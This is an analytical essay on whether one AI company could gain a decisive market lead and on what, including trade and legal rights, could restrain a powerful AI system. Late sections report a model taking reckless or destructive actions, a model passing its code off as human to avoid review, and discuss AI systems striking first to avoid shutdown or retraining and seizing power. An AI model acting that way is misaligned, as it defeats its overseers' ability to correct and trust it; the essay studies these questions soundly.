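The opposing view is that models are becoming interchangeable. Cloutier and colleagues think two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They describe a growing worry that AI models will become a commodity, like wheat or steel, which buyers choose mainly by price. This would be disastrous for the leading companies' profits.

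Both views could be right about different work. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A company that needs routine letters summarised can use the cheapest of a dozen models that are good enough. But a slightly better model may be worth millions to a company designing a chip, which may have only two or three developers worth considering. The routine work also provides income for developers behind the leader.

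A commodity market could still become concentrated at the top. If followers and open developers take all the routine work at thin margins, revenue from the hardest tasks has to fund the next generation of models, and it might be enough for only one or two companies to build it.

### The dispute over one project outgrowing the rest

The forces that Korinek and Vipra describe exist in many industries. AI may differ because it can help develop better AI, so a lead could make the next advance easier for the leader alone.

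In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build an AI good enough at AI design to improve itself, and that each improved version would be better at making further improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes fewer than one further split on average, but grows explosively if it causes slightly more than one. He thought a small team that was first to pass the equivalent threshold in AI might overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond.

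Hanson agreed that machines could make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one project would get most of the benefit. Farming and industry had each sped up growth greatly, but no single village or factory had taken over the world, because others copied, bought or traded for what the pioneers had. He expected intelligence to consist of many pieces of knowledge and skill, most of which any one team would have to get from others. A project that relied on itself would need to improve faster than the rest of the world's projects, which could learn from one another.

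Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how easily improvements spread. A team can get far ahead if it has the few deep insights that account for most progress, but if progress comes from thousands of small improvements, a rival can pick up many of them by hiring staff, reading papers or studying the product. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects with very different designs could use each other's parts, while Hanson expected them to share and trade.

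Events since then have fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's on this point. Several companies and countries have built similar systems, each has needed chips and investment from many others, and developers of open models have matched the leaders within months. But the self-improvement Yudkowsky described requires AI that can do AI research, and AI systems did little of that research for most of this period. The early record is therefore only weak evidence against him.

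A company might not need a sudden takeoff to get far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a modest lead in time could be enough if everyone's progress was fast. If the best follower is three months behind, the gap at the present pace of 14 index points a year is 3.5 points, which many customers would barely notice. If progress became ten times faster and the follower stayed three months behind, the gap would be 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at the present pace.

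However, the follower may not stay three months behind. If it can also use AI to work out what the leader did, it might copy each advance in nine days instead of three months, and the gap would still be 3.5 points. A fast pace therefore widens a lead only if copying speeds up less than invention does. That could well happen if the follower has to build data centres first, or if the leader keeps its best systems and methods secret. Kokotajlo himself later wrote that one of the post's key arguments was flawed.

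### RAND's model of a decisive lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to work out when a lead would grow and when it would fade. The model covers two competing economies, such as countries or alliances, rather than companies, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can.

The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in how much computing hardware they have. Some versions also include a gap in other capital, such as factories. Together these gaps determine how much richer the leader is. Each gap is zero when the two are equal.

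In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful. The gap in quality shrinks as the follower learns from the leader, and the gap in use shrinks as the leader runs out of new places to use AI. But each gap also widens the other, because better AI is worth using more widely, and wide use gives developers experience that helps them improve it.

Suppose the leader's gaps over its rivals in quality and in use would each shrink at a rate of 20% a year if nothing sustained them, and each point of the quality gap adds 0.3 points a year to the gap in use. If the leader stays 1 point ahead in quality, the gap in use settles at 1.5 points, where the 0.3 points gained each year equal the 20% lost. If each point of the gap in use also adds 0.1 points a year to the quality gap, the 1.5 points add 0.15. This is less than the 0.2 points of quality lead lost each year, so the lead shrinks. If each point added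 0.2 instead, the total would be 0.3, and the lead would grow.

In general, a lead grows in this version when

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*ₓ × *λ*_z

Here *β* is how much use improves quality, *ρ* is how much quality increases use, and the other two terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use shrink. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the left-hand side is 0.03 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

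Passing this threshold does not bring immediate dominance. In the second case, the gaps eventually grow by about 4.5 per cent a year, doubling in about 15 years. They can grow much faster if a lead in quality helps the leader improve further, as it would if the leader's better AI did better AI research. The quality gap then tends to grow instead of shrinking, and with plentiful hardware the lead is always unstable.

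Scarce hardware helps the follower at first, because the leader can't use AI as widely as it would like. But the leader is richer and can buy more hardware. If it reinvests enough, it can keep increasing its use of AI while the follower remains short of chips, and the shortage ends up protecting the leader. Slow investment in other capital generally delays this process without preventing it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each run, the leader started with a temporary advantage of 3 to 24 months. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the economies tended back towards parity, and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

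| Initial advantage | Back to parity, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Back to parity, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 52.8 | 22.2 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 62.0 | 20.2 | 58.4 |

A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies moved back towards parity. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but on average the leader was only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, so a growing lead need not be decisive within a generation.

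Of the runs with a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included self-reinforcing progress in AI. The leader's reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the remaining two came from the loop between quality and use alone.

Reading these percentages as probabilities would be a mistake. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Progress is self-reinforcing when this rate is positive, which happens in 62.5 per cent of draws, so the choice of range makes self-reinforcing progress more likely than not by assumption.

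In the model, the chance of a hundredfold gap depends mostly on whether progress is self-reinforcing. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of them, nearly four in five, ended in a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, only about one in twenty ended that way. Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress had a 10 per cent chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, compared with 51 per cent across all the runs.

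The top of the range is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating research would make software progress four times faster, then assumes that only the leader automates it, that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up remains out of the follower's reach. These assumptions imply that the gap grows by a fixed amount of about 0.5 each year. But the model uses this number as a rate of growth, so a larger gap grows by more. Starting from a gap of 1, adding 0.5 a year would produce a gap of 6 after ten years, while continuous growth at a rate of 0.5 would produce one of nearly 150.

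The ranges favour growing leads in another way. Both *β* and *ρ* can be anything from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of the two decay rates never exceeds 0.108. Sytsma acknowledges having no historical evidence for *β* and *ρ*, and presents the runs as a way to explore what could happen. The model also keeps the rate of catching up constant. If followers could learn more from a leader that was further ahead, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would stop growing at some large size.

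### Applying the model to companies

Companies differ from economies in some ways that should shrink a lead faster and others that should preserve it. An AI company that is behind can hire the leader's engineers, rent chips from the same suppliers and buy access to the leader's product to see what it can do, all of which should help it catch up. It can also raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, so its spending need not depend on its current income. Investors funded Anthropic in this way when it was far smaller than OpenAI.

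A country that falls behind in AI still has its own people and businesses to use its systems, while a company that falls behind can lose nearly all its customers, leaving it with little revenue and little to learn from use. The loop between quality and use could therefore be stronger between companies, if developers learn much from their users. Search engines provide some evidence against this, since Google's data would have improved Bing's results only slightly. But developers may learn more from the use of AI agents than from the use of search engines, because they can see whether an agent succeeded at a long task.

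The assumption that only the leader automates its research is even less likely to hold for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that whichever automates its research first may have weeks or months before the other follows. Whether that lead matters depends on how much the first company can achieve in that time.

Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that late action does little against self-reinforcing progress. A customer who wants to keep a second supplier therefore has a reason to give that supplier some work now, even if its product is slightly worse.

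### Faster progress and the gap between companies

Some recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) describes a study METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

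In November OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. On OpenAI's measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

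This is a striking change, but it concerns one company's models over time, and would show a growing lead only if rivals had sped up less. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on 4 December. Even with two curves, comparing levels works only if both companies measure loss on the same text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that loss leaves out everything a model learns in its second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that is ahead on loss could therefore still sell a weaker product than its rivals.

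The same curve could even show a follower catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models successfully, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep fall would be partly a recovery and might soon slow. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

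Loss broke from its trend, but two broader indexes of capability did not. METR has suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. It offers this only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Anthropic's acceleration is the subject of a similar dispute. OpenAI's scores sped up by about the same amount in 2024, when AI agents were not good enough to do much research, and nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance in training models to reason, which Anthropic got a year later. On that reading, the two bursts of progress are evidence that important methods spread from one company to another, and each burst closed or reversed a gap. On METR's reading, the company with the best AI may now be getting more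 help from it than its rivals get from theirs.

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because much of the relevant evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If the information would help them, Anthropic knows something useful that its rivals don't. But its rivals may have secrets too, so this doesn't establish who is ahead or by how much.

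## What a firm or AI system with a decisive lead would face

If one company had a decisive lead, one that no rival could close by investing, imitating or competing, the restraints on it would depend on how it used its AI. The leading companies now earn most of their money by selling access to their models. A leader that kept doing this would still have to leave each customer at least as well off as the next-best model would, but many of those customers would also be its competitors.

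### Customers who compete with their supplier

Cursor is a program that helps people write software. Its maker pays AI companies to use their models, and two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also sell coding tools. A supplier in this position can gain by giving a rival's product worse service than its own.

Suppose the supplier earns 10 a month on each of the 100 people who use a rival's tool, and 30 on each person who uses its own. The supplier slows down the rival's service, and 20 people leave, of whom 12 move to the supplier's tool. The supplier gains 360 a month from those 12 and loses 200 in fees, so it earns 160 more than before. But if another company sells a model that is nearly as good, the rival can switch to it, and the supplier then loses all 1,000 in fees.

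A company that controls something its rivals need can use that control to weaken them, which economists call foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models an AI company that sells several rival apps access to its model and also runs its own app. The company can weaken those rivals without raising its price. It can make the model slower for them, limit how much text they can send at once or withhold features, all of which are hard for outsiders to detect.

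In the model, better service for rival apps brings in more access fees, because more of those apps stay with the supplier. But it also draws users away from the supplier's own app and takes more computing power. The supplier therefore chooses the level of quality, *q*, at which the gain from a small improvement equals its cost:

*p* × *ρ* × *η* ÷ *q* = *α* × *m* × *S* × *s* + *γ* × *q*

On the left, *p* is the access fee, *ρ* is the chance that a rival app uses the supplier, and *η* is how strongly that chance depends on the service. On the right, *α* is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model, and *m* is the profit on each user of the supplier's own app. *S* and *s* are the market shares of that app and a rival app, and *γ* is the cost of computing.

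Suppose *α* is 0.75, *m* is 0.5, *p* is 0.15, *ρ* is 0.5 and *γ* is 1. The supplier's app has 40 per cent of users and each rival has 10 per cent. The supplier gives its own app a quality of 0.09. It gives rivals 0.08 if *η* is 0.1, but only 0.03 if *η* is 0.02. Besanson's *η* covers apps that switch to another supplier as well as apps that close, so it should be small when the supplier is far ahead, because an app that switched would have to use a much worse model.

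Besanson also gives illustrative figures for how large the gap in service might be at particular companies, 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These deserve less weight than illustrations normally would, because they don't follow from the equations. With the values listed for each company, the equations give no gap in favour of the company's own app, whatever market shares one assumes.

A supplier may also treat its customers well at first and worse later. Suppose an app could earn 100 a year with another company's model, but switching would cost it 40. Once the app depends on the leader's model, the leader can let the service decline until the app earns only 60. With a wide lead, the app would earn less than 100 with a rival's model, so the leader could let the service decline further.

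Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool over its customers' tools. Researchers could test for this by sending identical requests through a company's own app and the service it sells to developers, and comparing speed and errors over several months.

A supplier can put its customers out of business by improving its model, even if it treats them all equally. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, call this the wrapper trap. Suppose an app makes a model worth 30 more to lawyers by adding instructions and checks. If the next model does most of this itself, the app may add only 5, and lawyers will stop paying much for it. The supplier then has one fewer company between it and the lawyers.

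### When OpenAI tried to leave Cursor

In August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not give it any future models. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms before.

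Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, and Anthropic continued to supply Cursor. When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December, OpenAI agreed to keep its models in the program, now called Grok Build, and to include its newest model, Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how others can use the models' outputs.

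OpenAI may have wanted only those protections, though it also had a coding tool to promote. Whatever its motive, it could do little to hurt Cursor, which got nearly everything it needed from other models. If OpenAI's models had been the only good ones, Cursor would have had to accept its terms or lose most of its users. European law would have been little help, since the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave their provider, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out.

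A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," said Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power. The research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have kept supplying Cursor because SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, has computing power that Anthropic wants. If so, Cursor kept its access more because of who owned it than because of the business it gave Anthropic.

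### Models that companies held back

Companies can also sell most of their models and hold back the best. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. About a dozen partners, including Google and Microsoft, could use it to defend important software through Project Glasswing. Besanson estimates that this shut out 95 per cent of Anthropic's paying customers. OpenAI and Google have also limited some of their strongest systems to selected users or those who pay more.

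Two months later Anthropic released the next version in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking or dangerous biology, they pass it to an older, weaker model.

Anthropic also restricted requests for help with building frontier AI models because it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers, whose safeguards might be weaker. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to these requests without telling the user. This caused an immediate outcry, and within two days Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible one.

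Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several critics of the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying it to everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, accepts that Anthropic may have been motivated by both safety and competition, but considers the restriction legitimate as long as users can see it.

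The restriction would help Anthropic in both ways, so its existence is weak evidence of the motive. The protest shows that customers can still change a leading company's behaviour, but it ended only the secrecy. Competitors still couldn't use Fable 5 to build a rival. Customers learned of the hidden version from page 13 of a 319-page document that Anthropic itself had published. The hidden version affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, so they might not have noticed it from the answers for a long time.

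The US government intervened more forcefully that same week by ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The company was selling later versions to the public by the autumn, but no competitor could have taken Anthropic's best product off the market in a few days.

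Rivals took longer to respond. When Fable 5 came out in June, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, found it considerably better than basically every other public model. OpenAI had not released Astra by 28 August, but by early November Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI therefore took between four and seven months to sell a model as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld in April. The comparison is rough, because the index measures general ability and OpenAI may have had an equally good private model much earlier.

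Besanson expects a company that withholds a model to keep the gain from doing so until it releases the model. That was too pessimistic for 2026, when a competitor could end the gain sooner by building its own model, but it would be about right for a company whose rivals could no longer catch up.

### A company that uses its best system itself

A company with a decisive lead might decide not to sell its best AI system. Computers that answer customers' questions can't do research at the same time, and every answer gives competitors something to copy. The company could instead use the system to trade shares, or to design medicines and write software that it then sells.

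The closest existing example may be Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that developed unusually profitable methods of computerised trading. It closed its main fund, Medallion, to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the existing outsiders' money, so that the fund traded mainly for the firm's own staff. The fund has no outside customers who could leave, and the people on the other side of its trades can't refuse to deal with it because they usually don't know whom they are trading with.

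A company that sold medicines would still need buyers, who could choose older medicines or those of other manufacturers. These alternatives would limit what it could charge in each market it entered. Buyers can also judge a medicine by its clinical trials without understanding the AI that designed it, but the trials would show nothing about whether the AI itself was safe. When a company sells a model, thousands of outsiders look for its faults, which they could not do with a system the company kept to itself.

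Suppliers might have more power over the company than its buyers do. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each part of the AI industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms give a score of 1,000, and a single firm gives 10,000. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

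| What AI companies sell or need | Score |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines in the last row. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for such an input barely raises the cost of the final product. If the machines account for 2 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling their price raises the chip's cost by 2 per cent. But advanced chips can't be made without them, so a supplier that refused to sell could stop the leader from expanding.

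A supplier would rarely have a reason to refuse to sell to the leader. ASML earns its money by selling chipmaking machines, and it loses nothing when an AI company overcharges for medicines. A powerful supplier is more likely to demand a share of the leader's profits than better treatment of the leader's customers. It has some interest in helping the leader's rivals, because a chipmaker with only one large buyer would soon have to accept that buyer's terms. A government can also forbid a supplier to sell, as the United States has done with exports of advanced chips to China, but that is a political constraint rather than market discipline.

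Electricity companies are in a similar position. They could delay a new data centre by refusing to connect it, but they profit from a large customer that pays its bills. A leader could also build its own power stations if it had enough time and money.

Investors could restrain the company while it still needed their money. If each new data centre required another round of fundraising, managers would have to persuade people who could invest elsewhere. New investors would lose this power once the AI earned enough to pay for its own expansion. Staff would also lose the power to restrain the company by resigning if the AI did most of the research, because the company could carry on without them.

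### What followers could do

A follower can copy the leader's model by distillation, training its own model on the leader's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this on a massive scale. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had found ways around Anthropic's restrictions. Fable 5's filters screen for distillation attempts, but a company that sells answers to millions of people can't easily tell which answers will become training data.

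Followers cannot distill the leader's best model if the leader keeps it private. They could study only what the model produced, such as a medicine, and would learn little from that about the model itself. They would still know that such a model was possible, which might save them from spending money on the wrong approach.

Hiring is another way to learn what a competitor knows. After OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf failed in 2025, Google hired the company's leaders and paid a large fee to license its technology. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* notes that such deals let AI companies gain ground quickly without the risk that regulators will delay or block a takeover. A follower could make similar offers to the leader's engineers. But the leader could afford to pay them more to stay, and their knowledge would be less useful if the follower lacked the computers to apply it. If AI systems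 did most of the leader's research, perhaps no single engineer would understand enough of it to help.

Followers can also merge. If it costs $30 billion a year to keep up with the leader and two followers can each afford $20 billion, neither can keep up alone, but the merged company can. If the leader's progress raises the cost to $100 billion, the merged company can't keep up either. Two companies that are each three years behind also don't get to one year behind just by combining their knowledge. And the merger leaves customers with one fewer alternative.

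Finally, a follower may own something the leader needs, as SpaceX does if IDC is right about Anthropic. Refusing to sell it could slow the leader, but the follower would give up income it might need to catch up. The leader could probably find another supplier or build a substitute, and this would get easier as it grew richer. Followers would do better if they all refused together, but agreeing to do so could break antitrust law.

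These measures work best against a leader that still sells its models, employs people who understand them and buys from its competitors. A follower would therefore have to act well before the lead became decisive.

### An AI system that its operator can replace

An AI system might also pursue its own goals, for instance by using its operator's computers for work nobody asked for. As long as the operator can replace the system, market discipline can affect it only through the operator. Suppose the system earns its operator 1,000 a day and the best replacement would earn 800. The operator has a financial reason to replace the system only if its misbehaviour costs more than 200 a day. If the best replacement would earn 100, the operator may tolerate losses of up to 900 a day.

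Replacing an AI system is even more expensive for an operator that has competitors. A company that switched off its best system for a month could lose customers to a less careful rival. A company with a decisive lead wouldn't face that danger, but it would still lose whatever the system had been earning.

AI companies already accept some misbehaviour from very capable systems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. In another case, Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. These incidents are weak evidence that the system had goals of its own. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low and released Mythos 5, although an employee who behaved this way might well be dismissed.

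An AI company that operates its own system can retrain it to correct a fault, whereas a cancer hospital can't redesign its Keller scanner. The company's next-best option may then be a corrected version of the same system that is almost as capable, in which case it matters much less how far behind other companies' systems are. This works only if the company notices the fault and retraining removes it rather than teaching the system to hide it. Switching to another copy would not help, because every copy would have the same fault.

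### What a person could sell to a far more capable AI

If the AI system controlled its own income and nobody could replace it, people could discipline it only by refusing to trade with it. Its restraint would then depend on how much it gained from trading with them.

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The less productive country should make whatever it is least bad at, which frees the other to do what it does best. This principle, called comparative advantage, suggests that people would still have something to sell to an AI that was better than them at every job.

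Suppose an AI system can make 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make one. If the system could earn $1,000 an hour doing research, each meal it made would cost it $10 in lost earnings. It would therefore gain by paying a person less than $10 an hour to cook.

This depends on AI capacity being scarce. Once companies have built enough computers that anyone can buy another hour of AI work for $2, the system can keep doing its research and buy an extra hour to make the meals. If that hour produces a hundred meals, each costs 2 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that for a meal, so a person who makes one meal an hour earns at most 2 cents an hour.

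The person may still be able to buy almost as much food, because an hour's work still buys one meal. But other things may not become cheaper. Suppose a kitchen costs 5 cents an hour to rent. If an AI system makes 100 meals an hour in it, the rent adds only 0.05 cents to the cost of each, and a meal sells for 2.05 cents. A person who rents the same kitchen pays 5 cents to make one meal and loses 2.95 cents. People who already own kitchens earn more by renting them to AI systems than by cooking in them.

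Trading with people also has costs. If an AI system needs more than 36 seconds to explain an hour of a person's work and check the result, that time costs more than the 2 cents it could save, so it would do better not to hire the person, whatever the wage.

Some people could earn far more than this, because others would pay for a human singer or nurse even if an AI did the job just as well. But that would give them little power over an AI system with no such preference. If a human cook stopped work in protest, the system would lose at most 2 cents an hour. Because of comparative advantage, there is usually some gain from trade, but market discipline depends on how large that gain is.

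### The case for contract and property rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that even self-interested AI systems could have good reason to avoid conflict with humans if the law let them trade. An AI system today can't own anything or enforce a promise. If its goals differ from those of its owners, it can expect them to switch it off or retrain it when they find out. It may therefore try to disable them first, and people who foresee this have a reason to act even sooner.

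The numbers in the table are made up to illustrate the problem. In each pair, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI system gets.

| What people do | What the AI system does | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
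| Attack | Attacks | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Trade makes peace worth 5 to each, more than either could get by attacking. But a side that expects an attack will still strike first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Contracts let parties trade even if they don't trust each other, because a court can make either side pay for breaking its word. Both sides could begin with small deals and build up to larger ones, and each would then have more future trade to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that trade could continue even after AI systems surpassed people at most work.

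An operator that had to respect an AI system's contracts and property could no longer switch the system off whenever it chose. People would be giving up that form of control in the hope that trade would restrain the system instead. A very productive system could also legally buy up land, power stations and chips until people had little left to bargain with.

The main objection is that trade restrains a party only if taking what it wants would be harder than trading for it. If an AI system could defeat people easily, attacking might bring it 20 instead of 4, which is more than the 5 it could get from peaceful trade. A wider lead makes this more likely because it makes winning easier and reduces the value of what people can offer.

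Based on the meal example, if four billion people each worked 2,000 hours a year for an AI system without pay, the system would save roughly $160 billion a year at most compared with using more AI. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that saving is worth $3.2 trillion today. The people's land, buildings and companies are worth hundreds of trillions at present prices. War would destroy much of that value, but the system could lose most of it and still gain more than it would by trading for labour.

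History offers some support for the objection. *Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, examines how white Americans acquired land from Native Americans. At first, white Americans mostly negotiated for it, partly because settlers who started a fight had to do much of the fighting themselves. Once the United States had a larger standing army, after the middle of the nineteenth century, others did most of the fighting, and battles became more common relative to treaties.

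In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about whether machines share their values than about whether machines live under the same laws. If many AI systems traded with one another, they would need courts and secure property for their own protection, and any that robbed people could weaken the rules that protected them too. Each system would have to fear the others, much like closely matched competitors. A single system with a decisive lead would have much less to fear, and even a group of equals could protect one another's property while taking everyone else's, as the settlers did.

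AI systems may have more reason to avoid conflict with people while they still depend on them to make chips, repair power lines and build data centres. An attack that stopped this work would harm the attacker, so contract rights introduced early might have time to become valuable to both sides. But a system that expected to stop needing people could honour every contract until then, so its record would not show how it would behave afterwards.
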